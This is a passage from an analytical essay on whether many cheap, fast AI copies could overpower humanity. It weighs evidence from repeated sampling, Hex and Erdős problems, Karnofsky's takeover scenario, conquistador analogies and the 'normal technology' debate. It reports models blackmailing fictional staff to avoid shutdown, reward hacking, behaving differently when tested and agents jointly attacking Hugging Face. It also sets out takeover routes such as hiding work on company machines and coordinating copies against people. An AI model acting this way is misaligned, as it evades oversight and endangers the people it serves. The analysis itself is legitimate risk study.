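The gains were also much smaller than the formula would predict if every problem were equally hard. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems on the first try and 7.1% within 10,000 tries. With a 0.02% chance on every problem, it would have solved 86% within 10,000 tries, so it must have had almost no chance on most of them. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the problems in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that those models were trained on too little code,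 which more tries would not fix.

Within a family of models, the results suggest that a weaker model needs a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's tries to match its score. With more tries, the weaker models' scores followed much the same curve as the stronger models' scores, only later. When Brown and colleagues held total computing fixed, a small Llama model with more tries beat one nearly nine times its size on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always did better on the programming contests.

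Those models are now obsolete, but a much stronger one from 2025 showed the same unevenness. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, it would have solved about 11 across the two runs.

### When nobody can check the answer

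Brown and colleagues also tested what happens without an automatic checker. On a set of math questions, a small Llama model produced the right answer at least once in 100 tries for 82.9% of the questions, and at least once in 10,000 tries for 98.4%. The team then tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and by having a second model score them. Neither method did this reliably, and going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised the share of questions answered correctly by at most about one percentage point, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

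More votes can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer on 20% of its tries and one particular wrong answer on 30%, a vote among a few tries will sometimes pick the right answer by luck, but a vote among 10,000 tries will almost certainly pick the wrong one.

A checker that makes occasional mistakes has a similar problem. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, about 84% of the accepted answers are correct, but if the model is right 0.1% of the time, only about 9% are. Repeated attempts therefore require a more accurate checker on problems the model is less likely to get right.

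Good checking can take more work than finding the answer. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave each of five systems 24 hours to work on ten problems. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days to mark the results. Mathematicians can avoid this kind of review by using Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof, but somebody has to write the proof in Lean first. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof, which took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean. Most of those lines proved an earlier result that the 18-page version could cite.

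A machine can easily check whether a program passes its tests or whether a password opens an account. Checking a plan for a business or a war before carrying it out is much harder, and afterwards it may be too late to try again. Extra thinking should therefore help AI much more with the first kind of work than with the second.

### Larger problems

Extra speed also helps more with some problems than with others, because the work they require grows at different rates as they get larger. Comparing every item in a list with every other item takes work proportional to the square of the list's length, so a computer a million times faster can handle a list only 1,000 times as long in the same time.

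Suppose a computer has to find the one correct setting of a row of on-off switches by trying every combination. Each additional switch doubles the number of combinations. If a slow computer can manage 40 switches, one a million times faster can manage only 60 in the same time, because 20 doublings multiply the number of combinations by about a million. Planning often resembles this problem, since each further step multiplies the number of possible futures.

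A better method can sometimes make a hard problem easy. The number of routes between two places can double with every crossroads, but the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra found a way to find the shortest route with work that grows roughly as the square of the number of crossroads. No realistic increase in speed could have helped as much. A fast machine that never finds such a method may do worse than a slow one that does, although speed also gives a machine more time to look for methods.

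*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how the computing needed to play Hex grows with the size of the board. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 programs on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They learned by playing against themselves, and they combined a neural network, which suggested promising moves, with a search through possible continuations. Perfect play took seven times as much computing each time the board became one cell wider. If this continued on larger boards, a million times as much computing would take a program from perfect play on a 9 × 9 board to perfect play on a board of about 16 × 16.

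### Stronger opponents

A player only has to be better than the opponent to win a contest, and a much smaller advantage was enough for that. In Jones's experiments, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of their games. The standard formula relating ratings to results implies that a program with ten times the compute wins about 95%.

Jones noticed that a very simple game gives the same result as Hex when one player's computing is doubled. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. This game is repeated sampling with a perfect checker, so the match suggests that a Hex program may in effect hold a pool of strategies and pick the best. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games.

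The advantage ends once a player is perfect. On a 9 × 9 board, a program reached nearly perfect play after about three hours of training on a single graphics card, and any computing after that was wasted. But each increase in board width widened the gap in strength between random and perfect play. Few contests are as small as a game on a 9 × 9 board, and if this pattern holds more generally, larger and more complicated contests leave more room for greater resources to help.

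Jones also found that training and searching could substitute for each other. A program with ten times as much training could do about 15 times less searching at each move and play equally well. So if a program had to examine 60 positions before each move, ten times the training would reduce that to about four. A developer that can't afford more training can make a program stronger with longer searches instead, but for any one program, the benefit of longer searches eventually levelled off. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength rises with computing in a similar way in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

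Chess programs showed diminishing returns much earlier. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had his program Belle play against versions of itself that looked further ahead. Looking one move further always made the program stronger, but each extra move took several times as much computing and added less strength at greater depths.

### Crowds against champions

Chess also offers a test of whether many weaker minds can match one outstanding mind. Several current or former world champions have each played a long game against a crowd that voted on its moves.

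| Year | Champion | Size of the crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | More than 50,000 | Kasparov won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 | Anand won |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | About 143,000 | Draw |

Kasparov needed 62 moves and four months to win, and said he had never put so much effort into another game. The crowd played far better than the one Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten in 1996, apparently because it was better organised. Four young players recommended moves, and the voters discussed them on a forum. One of the four, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, recorded every suggestion and the replies that refuted it. Strong players began sending her their ideas, and the crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. Much of the crowd's strength came from this small group, with help from chess programs, rather than from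 50,000 separate opinions.

The game against Carlsen lasted six and a half weeks, with 24 hours allowed for each move, according to Michigan Public (2025). It used a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. Chess.com, which ran the game, had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin, LatestLY reported, but the crowd forced a draw by repeating the position. In *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, TarjeiJS quotes Carlsen as saying that the crowd had played "very, very sound chess", though perhaps not the most enterprising moves.

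Voting would tend to produce this style of play. It removes blunders because few people make the same one, but it also rejects a brilliant move that only one person understands, unless that person can persuade the others. The crowd of 143,000 people drew with its single opponent.

The evidence is thin, because these are single games and draws are common in chess at the highest level. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* also mentions that advisers helped the crowd in 2025. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Carlsen beat a crowd of his fellow Norwegians in 2014. Still, if ability simply added up, the crowds would have won all of these games easily.

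In 1997, two years before his game against the crowd, Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, which understood chess much less well than he did but examined up to 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue scored every position by the same rules and played the move with the best result, so it didn't need to persuade anybody. A group of AI copies could work the same way where they have a quick way to score their ideas. Otherwise, they would have to argue and vote like the crowd.

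### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best recent evidence on how far extra effort can take AI, because a proof is easy to check once it is written in Lean. Most of the news is about successes, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January 2026 that a database of attempts on a well-known collection of problems showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with most of the successes on easier problems.

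The collection contains more than 1,200 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains it, chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered especially interesting and difficult, and Epoch AI turned them into a test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports the results of five models that each made one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. An attempt counted only if it ended in a Lean proof or disproof that passed an independent checker. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

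The budgets were not quite equal at first. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Some of Astra's attempts actually cost more than $540. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a solution to a third problem. They estimate that at this success rate, one solution costs about $10,000 on average.

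They then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Erdős posed Problem 1 at 18, and it is probably his oldest unsolved problem. The first round of attempts cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions. Increasing the total spending to more than $220,000, about 11 times as much, raised the number of solutions to five.

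The table shows the same unevenness as the 2024 experiments. The model solved two of the problems every time and rarely succeeded on most of the others. If each of the 172 failed attempts had had a 2% chance of success, they would all have failed only about 3% of the time, so the average chance was probably below 2%, though it may not have been zero. At a 0.5% chance, about 600 attempts would probably be enough to solve a problem. At $300 each, they would cost $180,000, which a large AI company could easily pay for an important result. Three attempts per problem are too few to distinguish a problem the model would solve in 600 attempts from one it would never solve.

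A newer model soon got much further. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 proofs by a model it had not released. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the 68 problems, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's collection. thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and averaged three hours of computing per solution. Without knowing how many chips were running, nobody outside OpenAI can compare the amount of computing with Epoch's. But a better model seems to have solved problems that GPT-6 Astra had repeatedly failed to solve.

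First Proof gives clearer costs for systems attempting the same ten problems. Asked directly, GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that calls the same model many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. A system built on Kimi K3, a weaker model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run, and every answer it gave contained major errors. On these problems, spending far more on the weaker model did not make up for its worse thinking.

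In the previous round, ProofCouncil had solved seven of ten problems for $3,200. The newer model matched the earlier harness at about a ninetieth of the cost, though on a different set of problems. Heavy spending on repetition can give a developer some of the next model's abilities early, but those abilities soon become cheap anyway.

Organising the search better can also reduce the price. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which runs several proof-searching agents in parallel, solved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. According to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report, a much simpler agent later solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. The developers ran this comparison only on problems that the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the full system can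 solve problems that the simpler agent can't. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the nine statements come from only seven problems, of which four are unambiguously settled.

### Trying many problems once

Some of these successes came from trying the right problem. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. thezvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then solved one of the ten in an ordinary chat window. Those models could have solved that problem earlier if somebody had asked them to.

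The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* made a similar objection to an earlier result, the 18-page proof that needed so much Lean code. It argues that OpenAI probably tried its new model on many Erdős problems until it solved one, and that a model already on sale could reproduce the solution. On this view, the result shows how much the company searched rather than how clever its new model was. The objection is reasonable for a single announcement but weaker against Epoch's test, in which five models tried the same 68 problems and only one model solved any.

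For premise 3, though, it may not matter much whether a success comes from searching or from cleverness. Repetition is a poor way to solve a particular problem that is nearly impossible for a model, but many aims don't depend on solving any particular problem. Suppose an AI can break into 1% of company networks and has no chance against the other 99%, however often it tries. If copies of the AI try 10,000 different networks once each, they will still get into about 100 of them.

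## Whether human-level AI could overpower humanity by numbers and speed

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems with only human-level skill could defeat humanity. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He does not include lesser harms such as misinformation.

### Karnofsky's scenario

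Karnofsky starts by assuming that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate with each other against humanity. He postpones asking why the systems would do this and asks only whether they would win. He thinks the answer matters on its own because hardly anything today could end civilisation even if it tried, and people who add something that could should have to explain why it is safe.

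The usual argument assumes that AI has what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", such as the ability to redesign itself or to make plans that no human could think of. Karnofsky instead assumes several hundred million copies of an AI that is only human-level. That is more than 1,000 times as many workers as Google or Intel employs, more than 100 times as many people as serve in the US armed forces and reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

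The copies would then earn money by working as scientists, programmers or traders, and their earnings would pay for more computers to run more copies. Some would also work on running more copies on the same computers. Karnofsky thinks the population could soon reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

How soon this could happen depends on how much more a copy earns than it costs to run, which he doesn't estimate. Suppose 10,000 copies each earn $100,000 a year and cost $59,000 to run, the yearly cost calculated earlier from Claude Opus 4.6's prices. If all their income pays for running copies the following year, the population grows by about 70% a year and takes nearly 20 years to reach 300 million. If a copy costs only $10,000 a year, the population grows tenfold each year and reaches 300 million in four and a half years. Both times are too short, because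 wages would fall as millions of copies competed for the same jobs, and chip factories can't expand tenfold in a year.

Grace raises a different problem, which is that the money AI systems earn would probably go to people, because owners don't need to pay AI systems to work. The AI population could still grow, since owners will buy more copies as long as they are profitable, and Karnofsky himself expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous. But the copies would begin with no money or property of their own, however large the AI economy became.

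People could also switch off the computers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, and says the AI systems would first need some property where they were safe from shutdown. Human allies might own it for them, or the systems might hide what they were doing on a company's machines. He thinks a "relatively modest" amount of property could house a huge population of them.

It is doubtful that a safe base could hold the 300 million copies in his example. On his assumptions, one Nvidia H100 chip could run about ten copies, so 300 million would need 30 million chips and 21 gigawatts, the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors. Nobody could hide an operation that large. A million copies would need about 70 megawatts, which is within the range of a single data centre, and better chips would reduce both figures. A safe base could therefore hold enough copies for a large organisation,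 but to reach the population of a country, the AI systems would have to take over computers that people were already running for them.

Keeping the number of AI copies small might not solve the problem, because the world would still be full of computers that could run them. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An AI that got access to enough of these computers could multiply with little competition from other AI.

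In the last step, the AI systems use their resources to build or take control of more military equipment than everyone else has. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison addresses the objection that AI has no body, since such people could hire others, trade and operate machines from a distance. But unlike people on another planet, AI depends on our factories and power stations until quite late in the scenario.

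### Small advantages and the conquistadors

Karnofsky's AI systems win by gathering more resources than humanity has. Other writers think a much weaker force could win. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage. It points out that groups of people have often used fairly small leads in technology and planning to dominate others whose brains were no different. But it must matter which dimension the lead is on, since calculators have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades without gaining any power. Speed and numbers are more plausible sources of a decisive advantage, because they help with almost any task.

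The supplement's example is the Spanish conquistadors, whom Kokotajlo (2020) had already studied as a precedent for AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Around the same time, Afonso de Albuquerque took key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in about six years.

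The conquistadors' weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that their guns took two minutes to reload and that they mostly fought with swords. Many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. The Aztecs came close to wiping them out several times. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors won because conquest is largely a matter of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can start with a small victory, gain allies from it and use them in the next battle. While Cortés was still fighting the Aztecs, native allies made up 98% of his army.

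If Kokotajlo is right, an AI doesn't need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to start taking over. He imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

Many historians give disease a larger role. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor and many of his soldiers before Cortés's final siege. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso, and that even if it cost the Aztecs and Incas 90% of their strength, the invaders still beat vastly larger opponents. An empire 10,000 times the size of an invading force would still be 1,000 times its size after such a loss. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, so its strength could fall by much more than its population. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* points out that the disease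 also killed Cortés's allies. It puts the chance that the Spanish would have succeeded without disease at more than 10% and possibly more than 50%, though this is only an informed guess.

Local politics may have mattered just as much. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to point out that the region had many hostile peoples who looked for allies against whoever was strongest. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, could reasonably have thought they were using Cortés. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, adds that the Aztecs left government to local rulers and kept them obedient with displays of force. Because the empire depended on looking invincible, Spanish weapons and disease were unusually damaging to it.

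The conquistadors show that a small force can take over a divided society if it finds enough local support, and the modern world is divided enough to offer AI such support. But the conquistadors are a poor precedent for winning by numbers and speed, because they were few and thought no faster than anyone else. The Aztecs also could not cross the ocean to attack Spain, whereas people can enter the buildings where AI runs.

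A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk suggested that once an advantage is large enough to win locally, the size of the conquest depends mostly on how much there is to conquer. The richest people keep control of businesses that can grow to the size of the world, without being a million times cleverer or harder-working than the average person. Another participant asked why, in that case, no empire has ever covered the whole world. Part of the answer is that distant provinces are hard to govern and heirs fight each other. Copies of an AI could communicate across the world in under a second and would have no heirs, so these limits might apply to them less.

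### How much a cleverer mind gains

Grace doubts that power usually comes from mental ability. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but have no obvious control over them. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. Money, allies and a good reputation also bring power. AI systems would start with little of these, and without the right to own property or vote. People would also have good reason to distrust AI workers whose aims they couldn't check. Grace knows of no reason to think the more intelligent side must gradually overtake a side that starts with more of everything else.

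Grace's examples compare individuals, or animals that don't work together. A million people with an IQ of 130 who all worked secretly for one cause would be a serious force in any country. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI thinking matters. She writes that all AI systems together probably could not take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations. AI systems would spend much of their time on the jobs people gave them, and could use only the rest to gain power.

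That remainder could still be large. Suppose AI does a tenth of the world's thinking and spends 1% of its effort on gaining power. That is a thousandth of all thinking, but with 5 billion people of working age, it equals about 5 million people working full time on one project. Few governments could assign that many people to stopping the AIs. Whether the AIs succeeded would depend on how much of the work needed thought and how much needed things they didn't have.

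### Why companies have not taken over

Large companies already combine thousands of minds, pursue aims that differ from most people's, and seek power. Grace rewrote the standard argument for AI takeover with "corporation" in place of "AI", and nearly every step still seemed to work. Yet people mostly manage to contain the problems companies cause. If the argument is wrong about companies, its supporters need to explain what makes AI different.

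Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists several ways companies differ from a superintelligence. Companies are far better than individuals at work that divides into parts, so Boeing can design a better aircraft than any one of its engineers could. On work that doesn't divide, they are hardly better than their best employee. In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have found its strongest Go player, but it could not have combined its staff into a much stronger one. Adding people also doesn't make a company think faster than its employees do, and a company cannot redesign their brains.

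A company's members also have interests of their own. A director may refuse to break the law for fear of prison, and an employee who commits a crime for the company takes most of the risk and gets little of the profit. Every company also faces rivals, governments and customers, made up of people who think just as quickly as its own members.

Arbital compares companies with a superintelligence, so not all of this helps an argument about human-level AI. The Minecraft experiment also showed that teams of AI agents are bad at work that can't be divided. But three of the differences remain. A company staffed by copies could work perhaps ten times as fast as its competitors, improve its whole workforce in a day by installing a better model, and operate without human employees who might refuse an order. The last difference may matter most, because a plan to harm everybody would normally need help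 from people it would also harm.

Companies have conquered territory before. The East India Company, a private trading firm, won control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, when Mir Jafar, a commander in the Bengal ruler's army, betrayed him. The company had its own army and faced no local state strong enough to stop it. Modern companies stay within limits partly because governments are much stronger, and this would also restrain AI for as long as governments remained much stronger than AI.

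### Whether other AI systems would help people

Governments and any company that a rogue AI might threaten could use AI themselves. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable answer to stories about a single hostile AI, but thinks it fails if AI systems have different aims from people and are willing to work together. In that case, only the combined strength of AI systems relative to that of people matters.

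Suppose a billion copies of an AI exist and 50 million of them turn against people. If the rest keep doing what their owners want, they outnumber the rebels by 19 to 1, and the rebellion will probably fail. If the rest join in, people face a billion opponents, including the copies meant to protect them, and a government that had built more AI for its defence would be worse off.

Readers of the essay asked why AI systems would take the same side. One thought even a small difference in aims might stop two powerful systems from cooperating. Another asked why systems built for different purposes would not have goals as varied as people's. Karnofsky replied that the answer was unclear, but that the systems were reasonably likely to share goals if developers built them all in very similar ways.

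His reply is more convincing for copies of one model than for models from rival companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI did not intend. Models from different companies share many mistakes, but sharing a false belief about Colombian law doesn't mean they share a plan. If models from different companies don't side with each other, a takeover by numbers would need one model to make up most of the world's AI. A government could watch for that and avoid using the same model for attack, defence and supervision.

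Rivalry between AI systems might also lead one of them to act too soon. Cortés wanted to be the European who conquered the Aztecs, so he did not wait for a larger force that would almost certainly have won. According to *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an AI that expects to face stronger competitors later may likewise attack before it is ready. People might then defeat it, and the failed attempt would be a very clear warning.

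Karnofsky expects some warnings but doubts they would be enough, because people in revolutions can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to succeed. A reader answered that the defenders could also mobilise quickly, and that almost everybody would be on the same side, unlike in a civil war. The reader conceded that humanity has an imperfect record of cooperating on global problems. He also warned against expecting much from a war between AI systems, since human wars sometimes benefit animals without giving them any say in what happens next.

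### AI as a normal technology

The disagreement so far has been about how strong AI would be if it tried to take power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can prevent AI from getting power. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people owe their power to knowledge and tools rather than to better brains. They see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. Grace makes the same point about art. An AI painting by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022.

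Narayanan and Kapoor also think that speed is rarely decisive outside games. Where a job needs superhuman reactions, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits how accurate anyone can be. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI's success at getting people to donate to charity would not refute this prediction, because people often give willingly.

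One proposal for keeping AI from gaining power is to give each system access only to what its job requires, stop it automatically if it behaves oddly, and have auditors check it regularly. Supporters of this approach expect most companies to want such controls, since an unreliable AI is bad for business. They also expect that an AI would have to do well in unimportant jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, and failures like this make institutions careful. Adoption can also be slow because workplaces have to change. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

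If these controls hold, Karnofsky's numbers are much weaker evidence that AI could overpower humanity. A hundred million copies that can each only answer customers' letters could not act as an army. Physical work, the usual bottleneck, would slow AI further. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified systems and different pressures. This is a large gap in an argument about takeover, because armed forces are where a government would give AI direct control of weapons.

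*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, while the boldest users determine how fast AI gains influence. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important groups. AI companies use their own newest models at once, with little regulation to slow them. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Even in medicine, a study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval.

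These figures show that people start to rely on AI long before their institutions have decided whether they should, but not that anyone has given it control. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look over a treatment plan can ignore the answer, and we can't tell from a contract what the software is allowed to do. Still, advice can influence a decision as much as formal authority does, particularly if the adviser is usually right and the person deciding is in a hurry.

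The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why forecasting ability should peak at the current human level. In the 1980s the best forecasters seemed to be professional pundits. Researchers then found amateurs who did better, and later combined their forecasts to do better still. This history makes it likely that AI can forecast somewhat better than people, but it doesn't show how much better, and a slightly more accurate election forecast would be of little use in a war.

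The two sides are closer on control than they seem. The AI Futures Project accepts that restrictions and monitoring suit AI that is near human level, and expects them to fail only once AI is well beyond it. This weakens its reply as a defence of Karnofsky, whose AI systems never get beyond human level. But a better defence is suggested by its own comparison between thieves and spies. It says that ordinary security is good enough against ordinary thieves but not against a national intelligence service, and that a country facing one also has to make sure its own staff are not working for the enemy. Spies have ordinary human minds, and are dangerous because a large organisation supports them and some of them already work inside the target. Copies of a human-level AI could have both advantages.

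### What the argument needs

Cheap copying is the only advantage essential to the argument. A single human-level AI that worked around the clock at 20 times human speed would do the work of fewer than a hundred people, and no group that small has ever threatened humanity through the sheer amount of work it did. Low running costs are nearly as important. At $59,000 a year each, 300 million copies would cost almost $18 trillion a year, around 15% of world output. At $1,000 each, they would cost $300 billion, which a few large companies could pay together.

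Speed is useful, but more copies can mostly make up for a lack of it, since 300 million copies at human speed can do about as much work as 15 million at 20 times human speed. Speed would matter more in a short crisis, if people needed days to agree on a response and the copies needed hours. The argument also doesn't depend on superhuman memory, breadth of knowledge or judgment, as long as each copy is as good as a skilled person at its job.

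Numbers alone would not be enough for AI copies to overpower humanity. The copies would also have to act together against people, and some of them would need access to money, computers or weapons. A country with a hundred million copies might therefore be in great danger or in none, depending on what the copies were trying to do and what people had connected them to.

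## Why aims and deployment decide whether the differences are dangerous

As Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, much of the writing on AI takeover tries to show that AI systems might soon seize vast amounts of power. To conclude that humanity would lose control of its future, a writer also has to show what the systems would do with that power.

The practical differences could cause serious harm in three ways. AI systems could act against people because they have aims that nobody intended. People could use obedient systems against other people. Or AI could take over so much work and so many decisions that people lose their influence without anyone attacking them.

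*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* treats AI's ability and its aims as separate steps. It argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI that could disempower humanity, and that somebody will build it because of competition and poor coordination. It then argues that some of this AI will be misaligned, meaning that it has unintended aims, because alignment is hard and many developers will try, and that disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of misaligned aims. Only the first step concerns ability. Someone who considered each of the four steps 80% likely, given the ones before it, would give the whole argument a probability of about 41%, and a doubt about aims would lower that figure as much as an equal doubt about ability.

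### Misaligned aims

The pessimistic case about aims starts from the claims that human-level thought is not especially hard to build and that it is powerful. Evolution produced it without foresight, in a brain that runs on 10 to 20 watts, and a developer can give a machine thousands or millions of watts. On this view, a system that thinks ten times as fast as the best human hackers, follows ten lines of work at once and remembers most published computer security research could probably bring down most critical infrastructure if that served its aims.

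According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a machine's aims need not be related to ours, even if it understands human values in detail. Some people who accept all these claims put the chance of catastrophe above 90% unless governments take drastic, coordinated action to slow AI down.

The hacker example is weaker than it looks. An AI that works ten times as fast on ten tasks at once matches about a hundred top hackers, and large governments already employ more people than that to break into computers. Those governments haven't brought down most of any country's infrastructure, though they may not have wanted to. The claim about values has a larger gap, because it is only that an AI's aims *need not* be human. Justifying a 90% chance of catastrophe also requires showing that training usually produces aims that conflict badly with ours.

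Grace doubts an older argument that human values are fragile, which holds that a future missing just one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might be worthless. Grace replies that human faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learned from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People leave things out when they write a list from memory, while a system that learns from many examples tends to make small errors throughout. People also seem to learn their values partly from examples, and they end up with somewhat different ones. An AI whose aims fell within the human range might be no worse than a stranger with the same influence.

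She makes an exception for a system that realises it is in training and pretends to have the right aims. Its real aims could then be almost anything, and more examples would not help. A stranger with a million copies could also have far more power than an ordinary stranger, and people with normal human values have done terrible things when they had great power and nobody to stop them.

Grace adds that companies have a reason not to build systems that pursue a goal by every available means. Employers tend to prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who help the company succeed in ways nobody foresaw. This preference should push companies towards building more limited systems by default. But a company will tolerate some harm to others if the product is profitable enough, and it may not know in advance how far a system will go to achieve its goal.

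Evidence from recent models supports parts of both views. According to Amodei, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from their training text, and later training mostly selects among these instead of giving the model one new goal. He therefore rejects the theory that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. But he describes a laboratory experiment in which Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. Models from other companies often did the same.

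In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Claude cheated and went on to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that it was welcome to cheat because cheating would help the researchers understand the tasks.

These results are good evidence that models have absorbed something like human motives, but they don't show that this makes models safe. People also commit blackmail, and feeling guilty can lead them to behave worse. Critics object that such experiments push a model into misbehaving. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training tasks.

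Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's tests as tests. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it would treat a test as a real situation.

### Obedient workers and the people who own them

An obedient AI can still do great harm if the wrong person gives it orders. Amodei compares a large population of obedient AIs to a country of mercenaries, and one of his worries is that terrorists could use them for work they lack the skills to do. At present, people who can make a biological weapon have usually trained for years and have good careers to lose, so very few of them want to make one. Many of the people who might want to don't know how. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, but Amodei believes it could not have made a contagious weapon.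 If a model guided such a group through every step, the group's lack of skill would no longer protect people.

That danger comes from expertise becoming easy to get, and a single copy of an AI might be enough. The number of copies matters more when someone who already has power, such as a head of government or the owner of a large company, uses AI to get much more. Illegal seizures of power have always needed many helpers, who can refuse. When a group of Soviet officials tried to take over the government in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

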